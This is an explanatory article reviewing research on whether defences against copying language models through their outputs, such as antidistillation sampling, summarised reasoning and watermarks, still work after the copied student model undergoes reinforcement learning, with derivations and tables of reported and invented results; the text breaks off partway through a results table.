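# Do defences against model distillation survive further training of the copy?

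## Copying a model through its answers, and training the copy further

Model distillation is the training of one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap models that behave like large ones. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applied it to machine translation and produced a student that ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. The technique works just as well on somebody else's model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an API, which takes a question and returns text. A customer who collects enough of that text can train a student on it. The companies forbid this, and in 2026 they reported large copying campaigns.

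Researchers and providers have proposed many defences, which they usually test by training a student on the defended output and measuring the student straight away. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such tests can give a false sense of security, because a capable copier would keep training the student. A defence that works at first may not work after that further training.

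### From a request to a training example

A copier gains most from a model's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that the model writes before its final answers. A student model trained on these traces learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer, which is why *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) calls them an especially rich training signal.

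In one of the school problems that Javaheri and colleagues used, Uri pays 2.10 dollars for two burgers and a soda, Gen pays 2.40 dollars for one burger and two sodas, and the task is to find the price of a soda in cents. The copier sends the problem to the teacher, here an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and instructs it to put the final answer in a marked box where a program can find it. The teacher writes $b$ for the price of a burger and $s$ for the price of a soda, and sets up the equations $2b + s = 2.10$ and $b + 2s = 2.40$. It solves the first for $b$, substitutes into the second, gets $3s = 2.70$, and boxes the answer 90.

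The copier now stores the question as the input and the teacher's whole text as the desired output, which together form one training example. It repeats this step over a list of questions to build a training set. Javaheri and colleagues used lists of about 8,000 questions, collected one trace per question, and trained the student on the result in a single pass. The copier never needs the teacher's weights or probabilities.

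### What the student learns from the teacher's text

The training step is supervised fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. If $D$ is the set of collected pairs, $q$ a question, $x$ the teacher's text and $\theta$ the student's adjustable weights, the loss is

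$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,x)\in D}\log p_\theta(x \mid q) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,x)\in D}\;\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid q, x_{<t}).$$

Training changes $\theta$ to lower this number, which makes the teacher's text more probable under the student. A token the student gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, while one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes the student hardest to change on tokens it was very unlikely to write itself.

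The formula approximates a larger objective. Kim and Rush started from a sum over every possible text, with each text weighted by the teacher's probability of writing it. That sum is impossible to compute in practice, so they kept only one text per input, the best one found by searching the teacher's most likely outputs, which reduces the objective to the negative logarithm above. Javaheri and colleagues instead sample the text at random from the teacher, and they prove that the resulting training signal equals, on average, that of the full objective. Training on sampled text therefore moves the student towards the teacher's whole range of behaviour, including its errors.

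The loss does not depend on whether the working is correct. If the teacher's text wrongly concludes that the soda costs 45 cents, the student learns to write that. A defender can exploit this, although a copier who knows the right answers can discard such examples.

### Reinforcement learning on problems a program can check

In reinforcement learning (RL), the student trains on its own attempts instead of the teacher's text. The student tries a problem, and a program sets the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one. Javaheri and colleagues took their training framework from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and has the model write eight attempts at each question.

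The algorithm that turns rewards into training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each attempt against the others at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts at the soda problem end in 90. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it in the other six. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate what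 reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose and saves the cost.

If all eight attempts at a question fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing from that question. RL therefore depends on the student solving a problem at least occasionally. A student that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts (a quantity known as pass@8), while a student that solves it once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance. Zeng and colleagues found that RL failed when the training problems were too hard for the starting model.

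These mechanics alone do not settle whether a defence will fade or last under RL, because they give reasons to expect either. RL does not reuse the teacher's text that the defender altered, and if the defence taught the student habits that lead to wrong answers, the reward discourages them. But RL starts from the distilled student, and a badly damaged student produces few correct attempts to reinforce. Zeng and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning on conventional instruction data before RL could lower the final result, apparently because it narrowed the range of approaches the model tried. The effect of that data outlasted the RL even though the data contained no defence.

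Further training can also mean more supervised fine-tuning on text from other sources. This matters most for defences that aim to leave a recognisable trace in the student, since training on new text may erase that trace.

### Four kinds of defence

Libon and colleagues classify defences by whether they operate around the model, in a hidden mark, or in an alteration of the output. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark study, covers only defences that modify, corrupt or restrict the response. Sorting defences by aim is more useful for studying durability, because a defence's aim determines what counts as surviving further training.

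Some defences try to make a model's outputs poor training data, which is how *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) defines antidistillation. The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Yash Savani and colleagues. The defender shifts the teacher's next-token probabilities towards tokens that should make a student worse at a chosen task, and uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens those are. A stronger shift also makes the teacher's own answers worse. *DistillGuard* tried a cruder method, in which a second model paraphrases each answer before release. A defence of this kind holds if a student trained on the altered text still performs worse after further training.

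A provider can also withhold the reasoning. The commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models return the final answer with a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full trace. Libon and colleagues point out that summaries also reduce waiting time, so protection may not be the only motive. The test of this defence compares a student trained on what the provider releases with one trained on the full traces. The defence holds if the first student remains worse after further training.

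Watermarks help a provider recognise a student model without making the student worse. The provider places a pattern in the teacher's outputs and later looks for it in a suspect model. The pattern can be statistical, such as a slight excess of words from a secret list, or it can be a habit. *Asking Back* (2026) proposes a hidden instruction that makes the teacher end some of its answers with a follow-up question, in the hope that the student will pick up the habit. A watermark survives further training if the provider can still detect it in the student, regardless of how well the student performs, and does not also detect it in models that were not trained on the teacher's outputs.

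The remaining approach is to detect the collector and cut off access. Providers limit the number of requests and watch for accounts that act in concert. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' answers, describes a test based on the distances between a customer's queries. Ordinary customers' queries should produce a roughly bell-shaped distribution of distances. Generated or systematically chosen queries distort it, and a large enough distortion raises an alarm. According to the paper, dedicated detectors are still scarce for language models, and most ideas for them come from older kinds of machine learning. Detection is a batch-level defence, which looks for a pattern across many requests, whereas altering, summarising and watermarking are response-level defences, which act on one answer at a time.

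Blocking protects a model only if the copier stays short of data. RL cannot recover answers that the provider never gave, but it might make up for them. If a student with 1,000 traces performs as well after RL as a student that had 8,000, the block limited the copier's data but failed to protect the model.

### The gap, measured twice

The effect of a defence meant to weaken the student is measured by the gap between two scores, which is the score of a student trained on undefended outputs minus that of an otherwise identical student trained on defended ones. A tester can measure this gap after distillation and again after further training. Both students must receive the same further training, or the second gap will reflect differences in that training as well as the effect of the defence.

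We also need the RL-only baseline, which is the score of the same starting model after RL with no distillation. The copier could have reached this score without using the teacher. The figures below are invented.

| Student | Score after distillation | Score after RL | Gap after distillation | Gap after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation (RL-only baseline) | – | 44 | – | – |
| Undefended outputs | 40 | 52 | – | – |
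| Defence A | 32 | 51 | 8 | 1 |
| Defence B | 32 | 44 | 8 | 8 |
| Defence C | 38 | 41 | 2 | 11 |

A tester who stopped after distillation would rate A and B as equally good and dismiss C. After RL, the gap under A has nearly closed, and the copier has a model 7 points better than RL alone would have given. Under B the gap persists and equals the full benefit of the undefended outputs (52 minus 44), so the copier gained nothing from the teacher. Under C the gap widens, and the student finishes below the baseline.

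A copier who noticed that last result would discard the collected text and use the RL-only model, which scores 44. No defence can lower such a copier's score below that baseline, so the most a defence can take away here is 8 points, even where the gap is 11.

The baseline also helps identify when a gap closes for a reason other than RL breaking the defence. Suppose the undefended student had also finished at 44, the same score as RL alone. The defended and undefended students might then score the same after RL, but the teacher's outputs would have added nothing by that stage, with or without a defence, so the experiment could not show whether the defence protects anything. Scores near the top of a test cause a similar problem, because two strong students have little room to differ.

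### Three mathematics tests

Most of the measurements in Javaheri and colleagues' study come from three sets of problems with checkable answers. GSM8K comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) and has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. Minerva Math is the MATH benchmark run with a particular prompt and answer checker. MATH comes from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) and has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 5,000 for testing. MATH500 is a set of 500 MATH test problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept out of their training data and used for evaluation in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

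Papers use the name Minerva Math for two different benchmarks. *Llemma* (2023), which added the task to a widely used evaluation program, defines it as the MATH problems with the prompt and checker of an earlier model called Minerva. Zeng and colleagues use the name for a different, harder set, on which their RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B scores 38.6%. Javaheri and colleagues report that the same model scores 78.8% on both their Minerva Math and MATH500.

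The agreement is unsurprising, because Minerva Math and MATH500 draw on the same problems and so are not independent tests. An average over all three tests therefore gives competition problems two thirds of the weight. The training questions come from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, so the scores measure progress on familiar types of problem. MATH500 has only 500 problems, and at a score near 40%, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 2 points, which is as large as some of the gaps in question.

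## Distillation, reinforcement learning and both compared on the same models

Testing a defence after RL matters only if copiers would run RL. If distillation alone produced the best student a copier could get, testing straight after distillation would be enough. Javaheri and colleagues therefore began with an experiment without a defence. They compared the effects of distillation, RL and the two in sequence on each of eight base models, which had so far been trained only to predict text.

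### Eight models, the same questions

Five of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, two from Meta's Llama and one from Google's Gemma, and they range from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, both methods used the same questions, which came from a medium-difficulty set for the weaker models and a harder set for the stronger ones. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained with RL, except that the smallest student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The group lacked the resources to run RL on models above 3 billion parameters. For the larger models, they scored RL-trained versions that Zeng and colleagues had already released, and they ran distillation followed by RL only on the five smaller ones.

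The figures are average accuracies in per cent over GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500, with one attempt per question.

| Base model | Untrained | Distilled | RL only | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
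| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |

RL alone beat distillation alone on seven of the eight models, and combining them gave the highest average on all five models where the combination was tested. Distilling first added 6.2 points to the RL result for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.8 for Gemma, but only 1.3 for the smallest Qwen and 0.5 for each of the other two Qwen models. The choice of test problems alone gives each average a standard error of nearly 1 point, so the Qwen gains could easily be due to chance. A second distil-then-RL run on the smallest Qwen, done for a later experiment, averaged 40.6%, only 0.3 points above RL alone. The evidence that distillation still helps once RL is available therefore comes mostly from the Llama and Gemma models.

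On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a defence could lower the score of a copier who can run RL by at most half a point. That difference is too small for an experiment to distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

Some of the paper's tables are inconsistent. The untrained Llama-3.2-3B scores 2.2% in this table but 12.1% in a later one, and its GSM8K score rises from 0.8% to 21.1%, while its RL-only score is the same in both. The prompt is probably the cause, because the later experiment used the harder questions, which the group normally paired with a more elaborate prompt. If so, part of the improvement from 2.2% came from the model learning to respond to its prompt rather than learning mathematics.

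The discrepancy is larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one variation, the teacher tried each question eight times and the student trained only on correct traces. The paper describes the effect as a marginal improvement, which matches the results for the 0.5B and 7B students. For the 1.5B student, however, the table shows a drop from 61.1% to 42.9%. RL outperforms distillation in both versions.

The group also tried to strengthen distillation by using a teacher the same size as the student, several traces per question, and up to five passes over the data. On the smallest Qwen, none of these reached the 48.5% that RL achieved on GSM8K, though the best came within a point. Teachers trained for long reasoning lowered scores. A 7B student averaged 54.4% after learning from Qwen3-14B, compared with 80.1% from the usual teacher. Such teachers write very long traces, and the evaluation cut off every answer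 at 2,048 tokens, so the low score may reflect unfinished answers more than poor learning.

### The one model that did better with distillation

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 19.5 points from distillation and only 14.1 from RL. Javaheri and colleagues traced this to the base model's tendency to answer mathematics questions by writing a Python program and then predicting its output without running it. Asked for the square root of 10 × 15 × 24, it writes a correct program and the correct output, 60. Asked how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged, it writes a program that accounts for the repeated E but not the repeated L, and gives 2,520 instead of 1,260.

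Most of the mathematics model's correct answers contain code, so rewarding correct answers also reinforces writing code. The habit survived RL under two training frameworks. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B also writes code sometimes, but those answers are rarely correct, and RL removed the habit. Distillation did remove the habit from the mathematics model, because the teacher's traces contain no code.

By the same reasoning, RL may well preserve a habit that a student learned from a defence, if the student usually succeeds when it follows that habit. Qwen models respond to RL in other unusual ways, so the example is suggestive at best. The group also couldn't test whether RL after distillation would bring the code back, because the model, at 7 billion parameters, was too large for them.

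### Solving a problem sometimes and solving it reliably

A single attempt per question hides part of what each method changes. Javaheri and colleagues therefore drew 256 answers to every question from versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2B, and computed pass@k for values of $k$ up to 128. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

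which is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. A problem that the model solves twice in 256 attempts contributes less than 0.01 to the average at $k=1$ and 0.75 at $k=128$. A score at high $k$ is therefore a rough count of the problems the model can solve at all.

RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more at high $k$. So after distillation the student could occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before, and RL made it solve them more reliably. Distillation thus gives RL correct attempts to reinforce on problems where every attempt would otherwise have failed.

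Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had already compared base models with their RL-trained versions, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions led at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The group read the working behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

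They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation can add new ones. The claim about distillation has much less support, because it rests on a single distilled model. That model's pass@k curve lay above its base model's throughout, but the base was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the outlier in the table above.

Later work disputes how general the narrowing is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond what its base model could do if it uses a curriculum (a planned sequence of training problems). In the experiments in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), RL applied directly to partly pre-trained models improved both pass@1 and pass@k at higher $k$. But RL after supervised fine-tuning, which is the order a copier follows when distilling first, mostly concentrated the model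 on answers it already gave.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

RL's advantage in accuracy is surprising at first. An attempt in RL returns a single bit of information, right or wrong, whereas a teacher's text provides a target for every token. Javaheri and colleagues explain the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

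$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The order of the two distributions matters, because the first one supplies the weights. Write $p_T$ for the teacher's distribution over answers and $p_S$ for the student's. With the teacher first, the divergence splits into two sums:

$$D(p_T\|p_S)=\sum_x p_T(x)\log p_T(x)-\sum_x p_T(x)\log p_S(x).$$

Training the student cannot change the first sum. The supervised fine-tuning loss estimates the second sum, including its minus sign, from the collected texts, so distillation minimises this "forward" divergence. If the teacher often gives an answer that the student almost never gives, $\log p_S(x)$ is a large negative number and the divergence is large. The student therefore has to put some probability on everything the teacher writes.

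For RL, let the reward $r(x)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many versions of RL add a bonus for entropy, $H(p_S)=-\sum_x p_S(x)\log p_S(x)$, which is higher when the student's answers are more varied. The quantity to maximise is then

$$J=\sum_x p_S(x)\,r(x)+\beta H(p_S),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Now imagine an ideal teacher $p^*(x)=e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It gives all correct answers the same probability and all wrong ones the same smaller probability. Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\beta\log p^*(x)+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this into $J$ gives

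$$J=\beta\log Z+\beta\sum_x p_S(x)\log p^*(x)-\beta\sum_x p_S(x)\log p_S(x)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(p_S\|p^*).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the student, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising $D(p_S\|p^*)$, the "reverse" divergence, which weights each answer by the student's probability of giving it. Wrong answers that the student often gives therefore add a lot to the divergence, while correct answers that it never gives add nothing.

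Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and one tempting wrong answer, C. The ideal teacher gives them probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The student is too limited to match these probabilities and can learn only one of two other distributions.

| | A | B | C | Accuracy | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
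| Narrow student | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 98% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The forward divergence is lower for the broad student because the narrow one almost never gives B, and that term alone contributes $0.49\log(0.49/0.01)=1.91$. The reverse divergence is lower for the narrow student because missing B barely affects this divergence, while the broad student's frequent wrong answer adds $0.40\log(0.40/0.02)=1.20$. Training on the forward divergence would therefore produce the broad student, with 60% accuracy and both solutions, and training on the reverse divergence would produce the narrow student, with 98% accuracy and effectively one solution.

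The choice of divergence does not explain the narrowing on its own, because a student able to represent any distribution would match the ideal teacher exactly under either divergence. The narrowing has to come from the student's limits or from the training process. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result for RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model $p_0$, which GRPO can include. The best possible output distribution is then proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes narrowing to the reward term and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. In practice the penalty may not help. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128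 was much lower.

Losing solution B does not reduce pass@k on this problem either, because A is also correct. Pass@k falls only when a model loses every correct answer to some problem. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that RL does little to recover very rare solutions, but they call this explanation speculative. The limited number of attempts seems a more direct cause, since RL cannot reinforce a solution that never appears in those attempts.

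The formula with $p_0$ helps explain why distilling first is useful. If a base model gives A 20% of the time, B 0.1% and the wrong answer 79.9%, the best outcome of RL with the value of $\beta$ used for the table is 86% A, 0.4% B and 14% wrong. B stays rare because RL multiplies A and B by the same factor. Starting from the broad student, the best outcome is 49% A, 49% B and 3% wrong. Running RL on the forward divergence would be simpler, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that this would require samples from the ideal teacher, which nobody can draw. A copier can collect samples from a real teacher, but they include the teacher's mistakes.

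The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same mathematics to argue that RL can improve the answers a student gives without changing the rest of its knowledge, because the reverse divergence depends only on those answers. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can shift probability away from older abilities. If this holds for students trained on defended text, RL should correct damage that appears in the student's attempts at the training problems but may leave other changes in place.

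### Contrary results from larger models

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that distillation clearly beat RL on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The laboratory trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL and another on 800,000 examples produced with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, compared with 47.0% for the RL copy. On a coding benchmark, the distilled copy scored 57.2% and the RL copy 40.2%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares this result with one from the French company Mistral, in which distillation led by less than 2 points on average (60.7 against 58.9) on a 24-billion-parameter model.

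Javaheri and colleagues responded by scoring three public 32B models themselves. One trained with DAPO, a more recent RL recipe, averaged 93.6%, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.4%, and Zeng and colleagues' RL model averaged 85.1%. They suspect that Zeng and colleagues' training questions were too easy for a model of that size.

That shows that a good RL recipe can match distillation at 32 billion parameters, but it does not overturn DeepSeek's result. All three tests are easy for models this strong. DeepSeek also found a gap of under 3 points on MATH-500 (94.3% for the distilled model against 91.6% for the RL model), but its gap on AIME, which the reply does not cover, was more than 25 points. The reply reports 90.2% for the distilled model on MATH-500, about 4 points below DeepSeek's figure, perhaps because of the 2,048-token limit.

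The two experiments differ most in the strength of the teacher and the number of examples taken from it. Javaheri and colleagues collected about 8,000 traces from a 14B model, while DeepSeek used a hundred times as many examples from a far stronger model. Someone copying a leading commercial model is closer to DeepSeek's position. The small benefits in the table above, 0.5 to 6.8 points, therefore probably understate what a real copier gains from the teacher and what a defence could deny them.

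The two sides agree that a copier would continue with RL. DeepSeek left RL out of its distilled models to keep the demonstration simple, but wrote that it "could substantially boost model performance". Other teams then added it, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected their results. On AIME 2024, one team raised the 1.5B distilled model's score from 28.9% to 43.1%, and another raised the 7B model's from 55.5% to 69.8% and the 32B model's from 72.6% to 79.7%. These teams ran their own evaluations, so differences in testing may account for a few of the points. Still, the 32B model is ten times the size of any model on which Javaheri and colleagues could try the combination, so their finding that distillation followed by RL beats distillation alone seems to carry over to larger models. Whether distillation or RL works better on its own depends on the teacher, the RL recipe and the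 test.

### Published training recipes alternate the two

Developers already use supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (RL) on their own models. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, call this sequence a widely adopted industry standard and say that separate teams often handle the two stages. Javaheri and colleagues list Qwen3, Llama-Nemotron and AceReason-Nemotron among the models built with both stages.

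DeepSeek-R1 went through the sequence more than once. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran RL. It used the resulting model to generate many new answers, fine-tuned on the good ones together with other material, and ran RL again. Javaheri and colleagues count three cycles, apparently including R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone.

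*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage. R1-Zero, trained with RL alone, reached 77.9% on AIME 2024. The new model scored 59.0% after its first fine-tuning, 74.0% after RL, 78.1% after the second fine-tuning and 79.8% at the end. A comparison after the first stage would have put it 19 points behind R1-Zero, although it finished 2 points ahead.

Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment. They gave the Llama-3.2-3B student that had reached 30.5% a second round of training on harder questions. Distillation lowered its score to 25.0%, and RL then raised it to 32.3%. A copier could use another company's traces in any of the fine-tuning stages.

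### Whether scores before RL predict scores after it

A test straight after distillation could still be useful if students kept their ranking through RL. Kang and colleagues checked this on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU hours. In one set of Llama models, those with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning usually scored higher after RL too, but the earlier score explained only 43% of the variation in the later one.

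Some of the failures were systematic. Eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score than two passes after fine-tuning, but a lower score after RL. Training on the shortest examples also produced quick early gains but a weaker final model. With Qwen3, the early scores seemed unrelated to the final ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran RL from four checkpoints of one fine-tuning run and got the best results from the third.

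Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the fine-tuning loss instead of the data and gave 19 models identical RL on logic puzzles. The ranking of the losses after RL differed considerably from the ranking before it. For one small Qwen3 model, a loss that counted only tokens the model already found likely gave the best score before RL and the worst after it. The group's own method gives a token less weight when the model would be unlikely to produce the training text that follows it. On the same examples, this method raised one model's score after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%. A copier might get more out of the traces it has already collected this way, although the method uses the teacher's token probabilities, or an estimate of them when the teacher is closed.

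Pass@k predicts a model's accuracy after RL better than its earlier accuracy does. When Kang and colleagues varied which examples the models trained on, the rank correlation between accuracy before and after RL was about 0.7. With pass@64 as the predictor, it was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for a Mistral model. A defence that alters the teacher's outputs also changes the training examples, so pass@64 might show early, and with little compute, whether the defence will last. A defence that lowers a student's accuracy but not its pass@64 would probably fade under RL. However, Zhang and colleagues found that ranking models by pass@k at large $k$ did not always match their ranking after RL either, and neither group trained on text deliberately altered to harm the student.

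## Antidistillation sampling before and after reinforcement learning

Antidistillation sampling makes a teacher favour words that should harm any student trained on them. Javaheri and colleagues measured the damage again after training two students with reinforcement learning. It disappeared in a small Qwen model, as their main text reports, but grew in a Llama model, which they cover in an appendix.

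### How the defence picks harmful tokens

*Antidistillation Sampling* uses a stand-in student, Qwen2.5-3B in most experiments, to estimate which tokens would harm a student. The defender also needs a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the stand-in does the chosen task. Savani's group had the teacher solve held-out questions in the ordinary way and based $\ell$ on the negative log-probability that the stand-in gives to those solutions, so the loss is high when that probability is low.

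Now imagine training the stand-in, with weights $\theta$, on a single token $x$ that follows the text $c$. Training moves the weights a small step $\eta$ along the gradient $\nabla\log p_\theta(x\mid c)$, the direction that raises the probability of $x$ fastest. The harm done by $x$ is the resulting rise in the loss:

$$\Delta(x\mid c)=\ell\big(\theta+\eta\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big)-\ell(\theta).$$

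The teacher multiplies this harm by a strength $\lambda$, adds it to its own log-probability, and samples from

$$\tilde p(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{\log p_T(x\mid c)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(x\mid c)\Big).$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes sampling more random. When $\lambda=0$, the teacher samples as usual.

Computing $\Delta$ this way would take a separate gradient and a separate evaluation of $\ell$ for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. The group found a shortcut. For small steps, $\Delta/\eta$ approaches the inner product of two gradients, $\langle\nabla\ell(\theta),\nabla\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\rangle$. An inner product is the same in either order, so it also measures how fast the log-probability of $x$ changes when the weights move in the direction that raises $\ell$. The defender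 can therefore compute $\nabla\ell$ once, make a slightly worsened and a slightly improved copy of the stand-in, and compare them:

$$\widehat\Delta(x\mid c)=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\varepsilon\nabla\ell}(x\mid c)-\log p_{\theta-\varepsilon\nabla\ell}(x\mid c)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

One pass through each copy scores every possible next token. A token scores high if the worsened copy gives it a higher probability than the improved copy does. The experiments used $\varepsilon=0.01$. The exact derivative gave similar results but made sampling about eight times slower.

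Suppose the teacher is solving the soda problem and has just written $3s=$. The table gives invented probabilities for three continuations, each treated as one token, with $\tau=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. Javaheri and colleagues used both of the strengths shown.

| Continuation | Teacher | Worsened copy | Improved copy | $\widehat\Delta$ | Sampled at $\lambda=0.05$ | Sampled at $\lambda=0.18$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
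| 2.70 (right) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −9.1 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 4.80 − 2.10 (right, unfinished) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1.80 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +34.7 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

At the lower strength, the wrong number becomes six times as likely, though the teacher still usually avoids it. At the higher strength, the teacher almost always writes the wrong number. Values of $\lambda$ from different experiments are hard to compare, because multiplying $\ell$ by a constant multiplies every $\widehat\Delta$ by the same constant. The teacher's loss of accuracy is a better guide to the defence's strength.

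The formula favours whatever output makes the stand-in less likely to produce good working. That output can include stray words and broken formatting, because the formula does not specifically select for wrong answers. A later variant, antidistillation fingerprinting, is designed to mark the student instead of weakening it.

### The original claim of success

The main experiments in *Antidistillation Sampling* used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Almost any disturbance to a teacher's sampling produces worse training text, so the paper compared the defence with raising the temperature, which also lowers the teacher's accuracy.

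For the same loss of teacher accuracy, antidistillation sampling hurt the student much more than temperature sampling did. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89%, apparently on GSM8K, the student's fell from 65% to 56%. The same loss through temperature sampling didn't hurt the student at all. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the teacher scored 72% and an ordinary student 52%. When the teacher lost 4% accuracy, the student scored 40% with the defence and about 52% with temperature sampling.

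The group also asked what it would take to make the student worse than the undistilled model. They gave the undistilled model worked examples in its prompt for this comparison, because it scored very low without them. Raising the temperature made the student worse than this baseline only once the teacher had dropped to 20%, whereas the defence did so with the teacher still at 70%.

In another control, the group shuffled the penalties among the tokens and randomly flipped their signs, which keeps their size but destroys the information in them. They took the comparison as evidence that the gradient matters as well as the noise. Their training curves support this. The student was learning the defended text, since its loss on that text fell during training, but its loss on ordinary held-out solutions rose.

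The defence worked even though the stand-in was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model. This matters because a real defender would have to guess which model the student is. However, all of these scores come from students that had received no further training.

### The retest on a small Qwen model

Javaheri and colleagues distilled Qwen2.5-0.5B from an RL-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the original group's code and the same stand-in. They chose three strengths of antidistillation sampling, at which the teacher lost 10%, 30% and 86% of its accuracy on the training questions. They then trained each student with the same RL. The scores below are percentages, and the averages cover GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500.

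| Student | Average before RL | Average after RL | Minerva before RL | Minerva after RL | GSM8K after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 36.9 | 48.5 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 45.6 |
| Low (teacher −10%) | 34.9 | 40.8 | 31.0 | 39.3 | 47.5 |
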